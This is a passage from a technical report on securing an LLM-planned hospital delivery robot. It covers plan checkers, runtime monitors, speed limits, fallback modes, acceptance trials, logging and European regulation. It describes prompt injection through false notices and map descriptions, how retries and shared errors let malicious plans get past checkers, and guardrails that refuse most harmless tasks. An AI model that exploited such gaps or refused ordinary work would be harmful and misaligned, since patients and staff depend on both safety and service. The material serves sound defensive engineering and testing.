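When the judge blocks a plan, the planner can try again before anyone calls a member of staff. If an automatic retry takes ten seconds, 20 false alarms add a little over three minutes of delay. But retries help an attacker. With 95% detection on each attempt and independent errors, a malicious planner that gets three attempts has about a 14% chance of getting a plan through. Allowing only one retry reduces that to just under 10%, and a person should examine the plan if the retry is also blocked.

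### Monitoring a moving robot

A robot with a safe plan can still become dangerous while carrying it out. *Runtime monitors* check the robot's actions or condition during the trip. *LabGuard* (2026) converts written safety rules for laboratory robots into monitors that software can run. In a hospital, a monitor might check that the drawer stays locked while the robot moves.

These monitors have to be fast. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight VLMs in a simulated city. Task completion was similar whether the simulation paused while the model reasoned (91.3%) or kept running (94.1%), but there were 12.3 times as many collisions when it kept running. Tests that pause while a model or its checker works can therefore miss most of the collision risk.

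An LLM judge is too slow for this, as the earlier braking example showed. Liu and colleagues therefore propose using fast geometric checks to enforce hard limits at all times, while a language or vision model reviews the situation less often or when something looks unusual.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes RC-NF, a monitor that learns from successful demonstrations how the robot and relevant objects normally move. It can flag unusual behaviour in less than 100 milliseconds, which is fast enough for many movements. However, unusual behaviour isn't necessarily dangerous. The monitor might, for example, raise an alarm when a porter moves the trolley that the robot is approaching.

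### Enforcing limits at the motors

The last safeguard is a controller that limits speed, distance and force without using the language model. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) calls this *runtime shielding*. The main controller proposes a movement, and separate safety software changes it only as much as needed to keep it within the limits.

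One way to set these limits is with a *control barrier function*, a number $h$ that stays at or above zero while the robot is safe. Let $\ell$ be the distance to an obstacle and $m$ the smallest distance the hospital allows, so that $h = \ell - m$. The controller requires

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ controls how quickly the robot may approach the limit. For a robot driving straight towards a stationary obstacle at speed $v$, this becomes $v \le \alpha(\ell-m)$.

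For example, with a margin of 0.3 metres and $\alpha$ of 1 per second, a robot 0.8 metres from a trolley may drive at no more than 0.5 m/s. If the planner requests 1 m/s, the controller reduces the speed to 0.5 m/s. The allowed speed falls to zero at 0.3 metres. A real controller must also allow for sensor delay, braking ability and the speed of anyone walking towards the robot.

Force limits protect people who come into contact with the robot. The controller can limit the drawer motor's force so that a closing drawer can't crush someone's fingers. If the robot has an arm, the controller can stop the arm when a sensor detects more force than the task needs.

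The planner must not be able to change any of these limits. Like collision avoidance, they do not prevent a delivery to the wrong room, so the destination and drawer checks are still necessary.

VLAs depend more on these low-level limits because many other safeguards need a plan or action that software can read. The table shows which safeguards can work with a VLA that outputs only movements.

| Safeguard | What it needs to read | Works directly with such a VLA? |
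|---|---|---|
| LTL plan rules, including RoboGuard's | Named steps and a map | No |
| PROTEA | A complete plan and the state of each object | No |
| AgentSpec and RoboSafe | Named actions such as "open the drawer" | No |
| RC-NF | Positions of the robot and relevant objects | Yes, after training on successful examples |
| Speed, distance and force limits | Movement commands and sensor readings | Yes |

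Engineers can still use external rules to limit what a VLA does. For example, the rule that the drawer opens only in the right room works even if nobody can tell why the VLA made a particular turn. Liu and colleagues suggest that future VLAs should also output their uncertainty or an estimate of safety, which a separate monitor could check.

### When the planner and the checker are wrong together

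A second check adds little if it depends on the same false information. Suppose a VLM describes a patient lying on the floor as a pile of linen, and the planner tells the robot to push it aside. A judge that reads the same description will probably approve the plan. The speed controller uses distance sensors instead of the VLM's description, so it should still stop the robot before it reaches the patient.

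Both RoboGuard and PROTEA are vulnerable to inaccurate information about the robot's surroundings. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map, and the best-informed attacker they considered could read the map but not change it. PROTEA assumes that it receives the true state of the surroundings and that its judge is trustworthy. Its own state updates can also be wrong. If the simulating LLM fails to record that the medicine is in the box, the judge has no basis for flagging the step where the robot throws the box away.

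An attacker could use the map for prompt injection. RoboGuard's LLM doesn't receive the user's words, but it reads the names and descriptions of objects on the map. If the mapping software copies text from a sign into one of those descriptions, a stranger's words can reach the LLM that writes the rules. The published experiments didn't test this. Adding a warning to that LLM's prompt may help, but limiting map entries to a fixed list of object types is safer.

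Similar models can also make the same mistake for different reasons. RoboGuard's experiments used GPT-4o for both the planner and the LLM that wrote the rules. If two checkers each miss 5% of malicious plans and their misses are independent, both miss 0.25% of the plans. If half of each checker's misses are shared, both miss 2.5%, ten times as many.

Using models from different developers may reduce this overlap, but the hospital has to measure the overlap by giving both models the same malicious plans. Using separate sources of information is more reliable. Checkers can take the destination from the nurse's stored request, clearance from the ward's access system and obstacle distances from LiDAR. Defences against misleading images also help, because they make the scene description more accurate for every checker that uses it.

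### Fallback mode, and where a robot may stop

The robot needs a simpler fallback when the planner fails or a monitor finds a problem. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* describes *runtime assurance*, which pairs a capable but unproven controller with a verified safety controller. The system switches to the safety controller when the robot is about to leave safe conditions.

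In the hospital, the safety controller can provide the fallback mode. It uses a saved map, approved coordinates and distance sensors, all on the robot. It can finish a delivery if the stored destination is still trustworthy, but it accepts no new spoken requests. If the destination is in any doubt, the robot keeps its drawer locked and goes to a waiting place.

A robot in fallback mode shouldn't always stop at once. A robot that halts in a lift doorway can keep the lift out of service, and one that halts in front of a fire door can block an escape route. Engineers need to mark safe waiting places on the map and decide in advance what the robot does in each situation.

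| Situation | Fallback action |
|---|---|
| Someone is close enough for the robot to hit | Stop immediately, and move only when the path is clear |
| The robot is in a lift doorway | Move slowly into the corridor if the sensors show that it is clear; otherwise stay still and call staff |
| The robot is in front of a fire door | Drive to the nearest marked waiting place |
| The robot is in an ordinary corridor | Move to the side and wait, or finish the approved trip |
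| The distance sensors have failed | Stop, sound an alert and call staff, even in a doorway |

A robot that has to move 1.2 metres to clear a doorway needs only six seconds at 0.2 m/s. The safety controller must be able to make this movement without the planner, because the planner may be the part that has failed.

The robot doesn't always need to enter fallback mode when the checker rejects a plan. If it is still at its dock, it can stay there while the planner tries again. If the checker rejects a change of plan during a trip, the robot can continue to the original room as long as the nurse's request is still valid and nothing suggests a problem with the original plan.

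Attackers can trigger fallback mode on purpose, so it should keep as much of the service running as the hospital can safely allow. Robots that can finish their current trips lose much less time than robots that stop where they are. Staff also need a way to move a stopped robot by hand, because a robot with failed sensors may be blocking the lift.

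## Accepting the robot and keeping it secure in use

Protections can interfere with one another. A plan checker may reject a necessary detour around a wet floor, and a progress timer may raise an alarm while the robot is rightly waiting for a child to move. Before accepting the robot, the hospital therefore has to test the complete machine, with every protection installed, on the work it will do.

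### The same trips in four conditions

Testers choose a set of ordinary deliveries and run each one in four conditions.

| Condition | What the testers change | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Nothing | A nurse sends tablets to room 12 |
| Naturally disturbed | Everyday conditions, with no attacker | A clipped request, evening light, a dusty lens, a slow network |
| Attacked | One attack from the hospital's ranked list | A false notice, a false alert, an altered message |
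| Real hazard present | A genuine danger, staged safely | A dummy in the robot's path, a spoken warning of a spill |

Testers run every condition both with and without the defences. For the runs without defences, they turn off only the protections around the models, such as filters and the plan checker. The emergency button, collision sensors and speed limits always stay on. These runs are necessary because a notice that never diverts the unprotected robot can't be used to show that a defence works.

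Natural disturbances need as much care as attacks. *VagueBench* (Qu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shortened 1,303 household instructions while keeping the task the same, for example from "heat up the bread with the microwave" to "heat the bread". Across six agents, task success fell by 19.65% relative to the full instructions, and empty plans became 54.10% more common. A robot could therefore do nothing when a busy nurse leaves a few words out of an instruction.

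A robot's performance can also depend on the language of its instructions. In *NavTrust*, Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) found that one navigation agent succeeded on 59% of trips with American English instructions and 12% with Hindi ones. Another agent, whose training included several languages, succeeded on between 54% and 60% of trips in all four language groups. The trial should use instructions in the languages and phrasing that ward staff use.

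Pairing the runs makes the comparison more precise. Testers run each trip twice, once with the defences on and once with them off, keeping the start, destination and request the same. They alternate which run comes first so that the time of day doesn't favour either setting, then look at the trips whose outcomes differ. Suppose 12 of 200 trips fail only with the defences on and 3 fail only with them off. If the defences made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time, so they are probably causing failures.

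### What the robot has to achieve

The hospital fixes the pass criteria before the first run. The example targets below apply to the robot with its defences on and build on the service levels set at the start.

| Measure | Normal | Naturally disturbed | Attacked | Real hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success, at least | 95% | 90% | 85% | 85%, once the hazard has gone |
| Slowest responses | 99% within 10 s | 99% within 10 s | Answer or fallback mode within 10 s | 99% within 10 s |
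| Needless stops per robot per day, at most | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Missed hazards | – | – | – | None |
| Recovery time, at most | – | 1 min | 1 min alone, 15 min with staff | 1 min |

Recovery time runs from the end of the disturbance until the robot resumes useful work. Regardless of the results in the table, the robot fails if it even once gives tablets to the wrong person or opens its drawer without authorization.

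A defence can block nearly every attack and still fail. Consider these illustrative results:

| Result | Defences off | Defences on | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that reach their goal | 30% | 3% | 5% or less |
| Normal trips completed | 96% | 89% | 95% or more |
| 99th-percentile response | 8 s | 14 s | 10 s or less |
| Needless stops per robot per day | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1 or less |
| Staged hazards missed | 0 of 60 | 3 of 60 | None |

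The defence cuts the attack success rate by nine tenths. If an attacker makes ten attempts a day, it prevents fewer than three of them, while the drop in normal success causes 42 more failed deliveries across 600 daily trips. The missed hazards are even worse, perhaps because the defence has trained the planner to discount warnings.

Published results also show that safety measures can reduce task completion. RoboSafe cut harm more than any other guardrail in the household comparison described earlier, but it blocked 91% of harmless tasks. In *IS-Bench*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) told models to list possible dangers before planning, which on average improved safety by 9.3% and reduced task success by 9.4%.

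One of their measures, *safety recall*, can improve even when the robot completes no tasks. It is the share of safety conditions the robot meets, counting only those that its own actions trigger. With the longer safety instructions, the smallest Qwen model's recall rose from 29.9% to 40.5%, while its task success fell from 9.8% to zero. *Safe success*, the share of tasks completed without breaking any safety condition, is harder to inflate. For the largest Qwen model, safe success rose only from 27.3% to 29.8%, although recall rose from 42.0% to 67.9%.

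For the same reason the hospital shouldn't average its criteria into one score, because a fast response can't make up for a missed hazard.

Some protections improve both safety and service. Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, added simple software that uses depth readings and recent movement to block forward steps likely to cause a collision. In simulations where collisions stopped the robot, the software removed 62–98% of the steps that caused contact and raised task success by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points, because the robot no longer got stuck against walls.

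### How many trials are enough

A robot that resists 20 attacks may simply have been lucky. If each independent trial fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the *rule of three*, if a robot has no failures in 300 independent trials, its failure rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence, while no misses in 60 staged hazards only puts its miss rate below about 5%.

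One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. With one failure, the testers would need roughly 475 trials to support a rate below 1%. If the supplier repairs the fault, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested the robot before the repair.

The rule also applies only to the attacks tested, in the proportions used. If 300 trials are split equally among six kinds of attack, each kind gets 50, which supports a rate below about 6% for that kind. Repeating the same notice adds little evidence, and the result doesn't cover notices that nobody tried.

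Even a 1% attack success rate may be too high if an attacker is persistent. At that rate, an attacker who makes 80 attempts a day has a 55% chance of succeeding at least once that day.

Targets for normal operation also need a margin. To be 95% confident that the true task success rate is at least 95%, the hospital can accept no more than eight failures in 300 normal trips, an observed success rate of at least 97.3%.

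### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Testing a robot against a fixed list of attacks mainly shows whether the supplier has dealt with those attacks. A real attacker can watch a notice fail, reword it and try again. In the comparison of guardrails by Wang and colleagues, one of the five attacks automatically refined its prompts over ten rounds, but only against the planner. None of the five was tuned against the guardrails, so the guardrails' results are probably too favourable. RoboGuard, for example, stopped fewer attacks when the attacker could see its rules.

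The hospital's trial should therefore include testers who know how each defence works and can see why an attempt failed. They get a fixed amount of time and access, such as five working days with the access a visitor or contractor would have. Each attempt builds on the last, so the attempts are not independent and the rule of three doesn't apply. If the testers find nothing, that shows only that people with their skills, access and time didn't find a successful attack.

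When the team finds attacks that work, other testers repeat the best ones unchanged on new trips to measure how often they succeed. The supplier should not see these attacks before the trial. After a repair, the team needs time to try new attacks on the repaired version, or the hospital will learn only that the old wording no longer works.

### What simulation can settle first

Liu and colleagues recommend starting in standard simulators, then testing whether attacks still work with realistic sensors, and finally running the complete physical robot. Simulation works well for trying thousands of wordings, finding rare combinations of faults and checking fixed rules such as the stored destination. It can also show that a defence is unsuitable without a week of testing on the ward, for example if a plan checker rejects 10% of harmless simulated deliveries.

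The simulator's settings can affect a robot's measured success rate as much as an attack does. Many navigation tests let a robot that hits a wall slide along it and carry on. Pham and colleagues tested six agents with this setting and found contact in 38.5–56.8% of the trips counted as successful. When they made collisions block the robot instead, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. Contact here means that the floor map cut a movement short; the simulator did not model physical impacts. A supplier who quotes a simulated success rate should state which setting it used and how many trips involved contact.

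Simulation can't show how well the microphone works beside a noisy lift, whether a printed pattern survives glare, or how long a nurse takes to restart the robot. The 2025 benchmark paper *SafeMind* also notes that simulated objects may float in mid-air, which makes safety results less believable. The hospital should therefore reserve its physical trials for these questions and for the attacks that worked best in simulation.

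### Which conditions the new benchmarks cover

Researchers published many benchmarks in 2025 and 2026, and each covers part of the hospital's trial. Jiang and colleagues test natural disturbance by comparing seven navigation agents with clean and degraded camera images, depth readings and instructions. VLFM withstood camera faults best, keeping 94% of its normal success on average, but noise in the depth readings reduced its success from 50% to zero. A good robustness score for one sensor therefore doesn't predict robustness for another. *VLN-NF* (2026) tests instructions with a false premise, such as a request to find something that isn't there. It warns that a robot trained to report "not found" may give up when a request is merely ambiguous.

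*The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) focuses on attacks that place malicious instructions in the robot's surroundings. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes AGENTSAFE, a benchmark that has 8,100 hazardous instructions and scores perception, planning and execution separately. Some models recognised hazards well but almost never refused the instructions.

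The hazard benchmarks are the most useful templates for staging a danger when testing a robot. IS-Bench has 161 household scenes with 388 risks, and checks whether the robot deals with each risk at the right moment. Wiping a dirty plate after putting an apple on it counts as a failure, even though the final scene looks clean. *CAPSafe* (2026) puts several hazards into one long task. *SAVeS* (2026) pairs a safe and an unsafe picture with the same instruction and scores needless refusals separately from correct ones. *HazardArena* (2026) uses similar paired scenes for vision-language-action models. A hospital can do the same by running the robot on the same trip with and without a spill.

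| Benchmark | Conditions covered |
|---|---|
| NavTrust, by Jiang and colleagues | Normal, naturally disturbed, some attacks through text |
| VagueBench, by Qu and colleagues | Normal, naturally disturbed |
| *VLN-NF* | Naturally disturbed, through mistaken requests |
| VLN-SAFE, by Pham and colleagues | Normal, with collisions counted |
| Guardrail comparison by Wang and colleagues | Normal, attacked through the request |
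| *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* | Attacked through the surroundings |
| AGENTSAFE | Attacked through hazardous instructions |
| IS-Bench, by Lu and colleagues | Real hazards during ordinary tasks |
| *CAPSafe*, *SafeMind* | Real hazards at different stages of a task |
| *SAVeS*, *HazardArena* | Matched safe and hazardous scenes |

No single benchmark covers the whole trial. Passing several isn't equivalent to passing the trial either, because their tasks and robots differ, and a defence tuned for one may do badly on another. Liu and colleagues want future benchmarks to run every kind of attack on the same set of tasks, all of which the robot can complete without interference. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis* also finds that most tests of embodied agents still take place in household simulators, so a supplier's benchmark results can help the hospital choose what to test but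 can't replace its own trial.

### Logs that connect a sentence to a movement

Once the robot is in service, the hospital needs to be able to reconstruct what happened on any trip. Liu and colleagues recommend keeping test logs at the model, planning, action and physical levels, and the same structure works on the ward. All entries for a trip carry the same trip number. The example log below shows a false notice being stopped by the plan checker.

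| Time | Level | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Request | Nurse's account asks for delivery to room 12 |
| 10:04:30 | Input | Camera image contains readable text |
| 10:04:32 | Plan | Model version 5, prompt version 9, proposes room 21 |
| 10:04:32 | Check | Rejected, because nobody authorised room 21 |
| 10:04:33 | Command | Continue to room 12 |
| 10:05:40 | Motion | Robot stands outside room 12, confirmed by position data |

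The robot, the server and the cloud service need synchronised clocks, because an error of three seconds here could make the logs show the new plan before the image that caused it. The robot should send copies of its logs to a log server that it can add to but not edit, so that an intruder on one robot can't erase the evidence.

Keeping every camera image would create a large store of pictures of patients. One compromise is to keep images only from the 30 seconds around a stop, a rejected plan or a staff report, and delete them after a fixed period unless someone is investigating.

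### Retesting after a change

The acceptance result applies only to the tested combination of model, instructions, map and software, so the hospital needs a rule for which tests to repeat when any of these changes.

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| New planner, VLM or VLA, or a new version | The full trial |
| Standing instructions or plan-checker rules | A sample of trips in all four conditions, and every attack that has ever worked |
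| Map | Each changed destination, and hazard trips nearby |
| Camera or microphone | Natural disturbances and attacks that use that sensor |
| Middleware, keys or network | Response times and the staged security faults |

After the tests, the hospital can install the new version on one robot for a few days before updating the other 19.

A cloud provider may change its model without telling anyone, even if the contract forbids it. The daily set of identical requests described earlier can reveal this, but the hospital has to decide how much change should set off an alarm. Suppose it sends 50 requests each morning and each plan has a 2% chance of differing for no important reason, so that one differs on an average day. An alarm set at five or more differences would go off by chance about once a year. If a new model changed 15% of the plans, the alarm would have about an 89% chance of going off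 on the first morning.

Some of the 50 test cases should be old attacks and genuine hazard warnings, because a new model could handle deliveries just as the old one did but react differently to a false notice. When the alarm goes off, the robots use pre-approved plans or a fallback mode until the hospital has retested them.

### When a robot stops and nobody knows why

Ward staff shouldn't have to diagnose an attack. They need a short procedure that keeps people safe and preserves the evidence:

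1. Look for a real hazard, and move the robot by hand if it blocks a door or lift.
2. Press a button that saves the log and camera images from the last few minutes.
3. Note anything unusual nearby, such as a new notice, a strange object or a loudspeaker.
4. Restart the robot once, if the path is clear and its drawer is locked.
5. If it stops again, or another robot stops in the same place, call the technical team and deliver the medicine by hand.

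The technical team compares the saved log with logs from other stops. The cause is probably in the surroundings if different robots stop in the same corridor, and in the robot itself if only one robot stops, wherever it is in the building. If stops begin across the fleet at the same minute, the team first checks the shared model, map or network.

To isolate a suspect robot, the team blocks its key on the server, rejects its messages to other robots and stops it from changing the shared map. Its collision sensors and emergency button keep working. The team copies the robot's memory before switching it off, since a restart may erase evidence. They also review the map entries it has made since it was last known to be sound, because blocking its key doesn't remove false entries that the other 19 robots already use.

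If one robot is out of service for a whole day, the fleet loses 16 robot-hours, five times the 3.2 that the hospital allows it to lose. A spare robot would make staff much less reluctant to isolate a suspect machine. The acceptance trial should include an isolation drill, with a time limit for cutting off the robot and a check that the others keep delivering.

### What European law and ISO standards require

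The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. This would normally include a delivery robot, but the Act excludes products covered by the EU's medical-device regulations. Most of the Act's duties fall on manufacturers, and the duties take effect at different times.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. This duty also covers products already on the market.

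The main design and maintenance duties apply from 11 December 2027. They include secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, resilience to denial of service, and security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. These requirements do not apply to a robot placed on the market before that date unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A hospital buying a robot in late 2026 should therefore include the requirements in the contract.

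The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, remains in force. Where the risks call for it, the new regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could create a hazardous situation. Machinery must also collect evidence of changes to safety-critical software. Manufacturers must make it possible to keep a record of safety software versions for five years after each upload, and software-based safety systems must keep data on their safety decisions for one year.

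A hospital that substantially modifies a robot can take on legal duties as its manufacturer. Under the regulation, this happens if the manufacturer did not plan the change and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to need further protective measures. Replacing the planner could meet these conditions, so the hospital should get the manufacturer's agreement first.

The ISO standards are voluntary unless a contract or law makes them binding. ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2, both revised in 2025, cover industrial robots and their installation. They address cybersecurity where it affects safety but exclude service robots that the public can reach, so they might apply to an arm in the hospital's closed laundry but not to the robot in the corridor. ISO 13482:2014 is more relevant because it covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots, but it deals with physical safety and predates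 LLM planners. ISO has been revising the standard to cover service robots more generally, so a contract should name the edition that the supplier has followed.

These texts leave much of the language model's behaviour unspecified. The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, but prompt injection is a known weakness of LLMs in general, and the act sets no acceptable success rate for such attacks. The act counts remote processing as part of the product only if the robot needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer designed the software or is responsible for its design. It is debatable whether that includes another company's general-purpose LLM.

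The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess certain machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions. If the LLM only plans deliveries and a separate controller handles safety, this requirement may not apply to the planner. That gives manufacturers a good reason to keep the model out of the safety controller, but nobody outside the company then has to check whether a notice can make the robot take the tablets to room 21. These laws and standards don't specify how many false alerts a robot must withstand or what to retest when a cloud model changes, so the hospital has to put its own pass criteria and retesting rules into the purchase contract.
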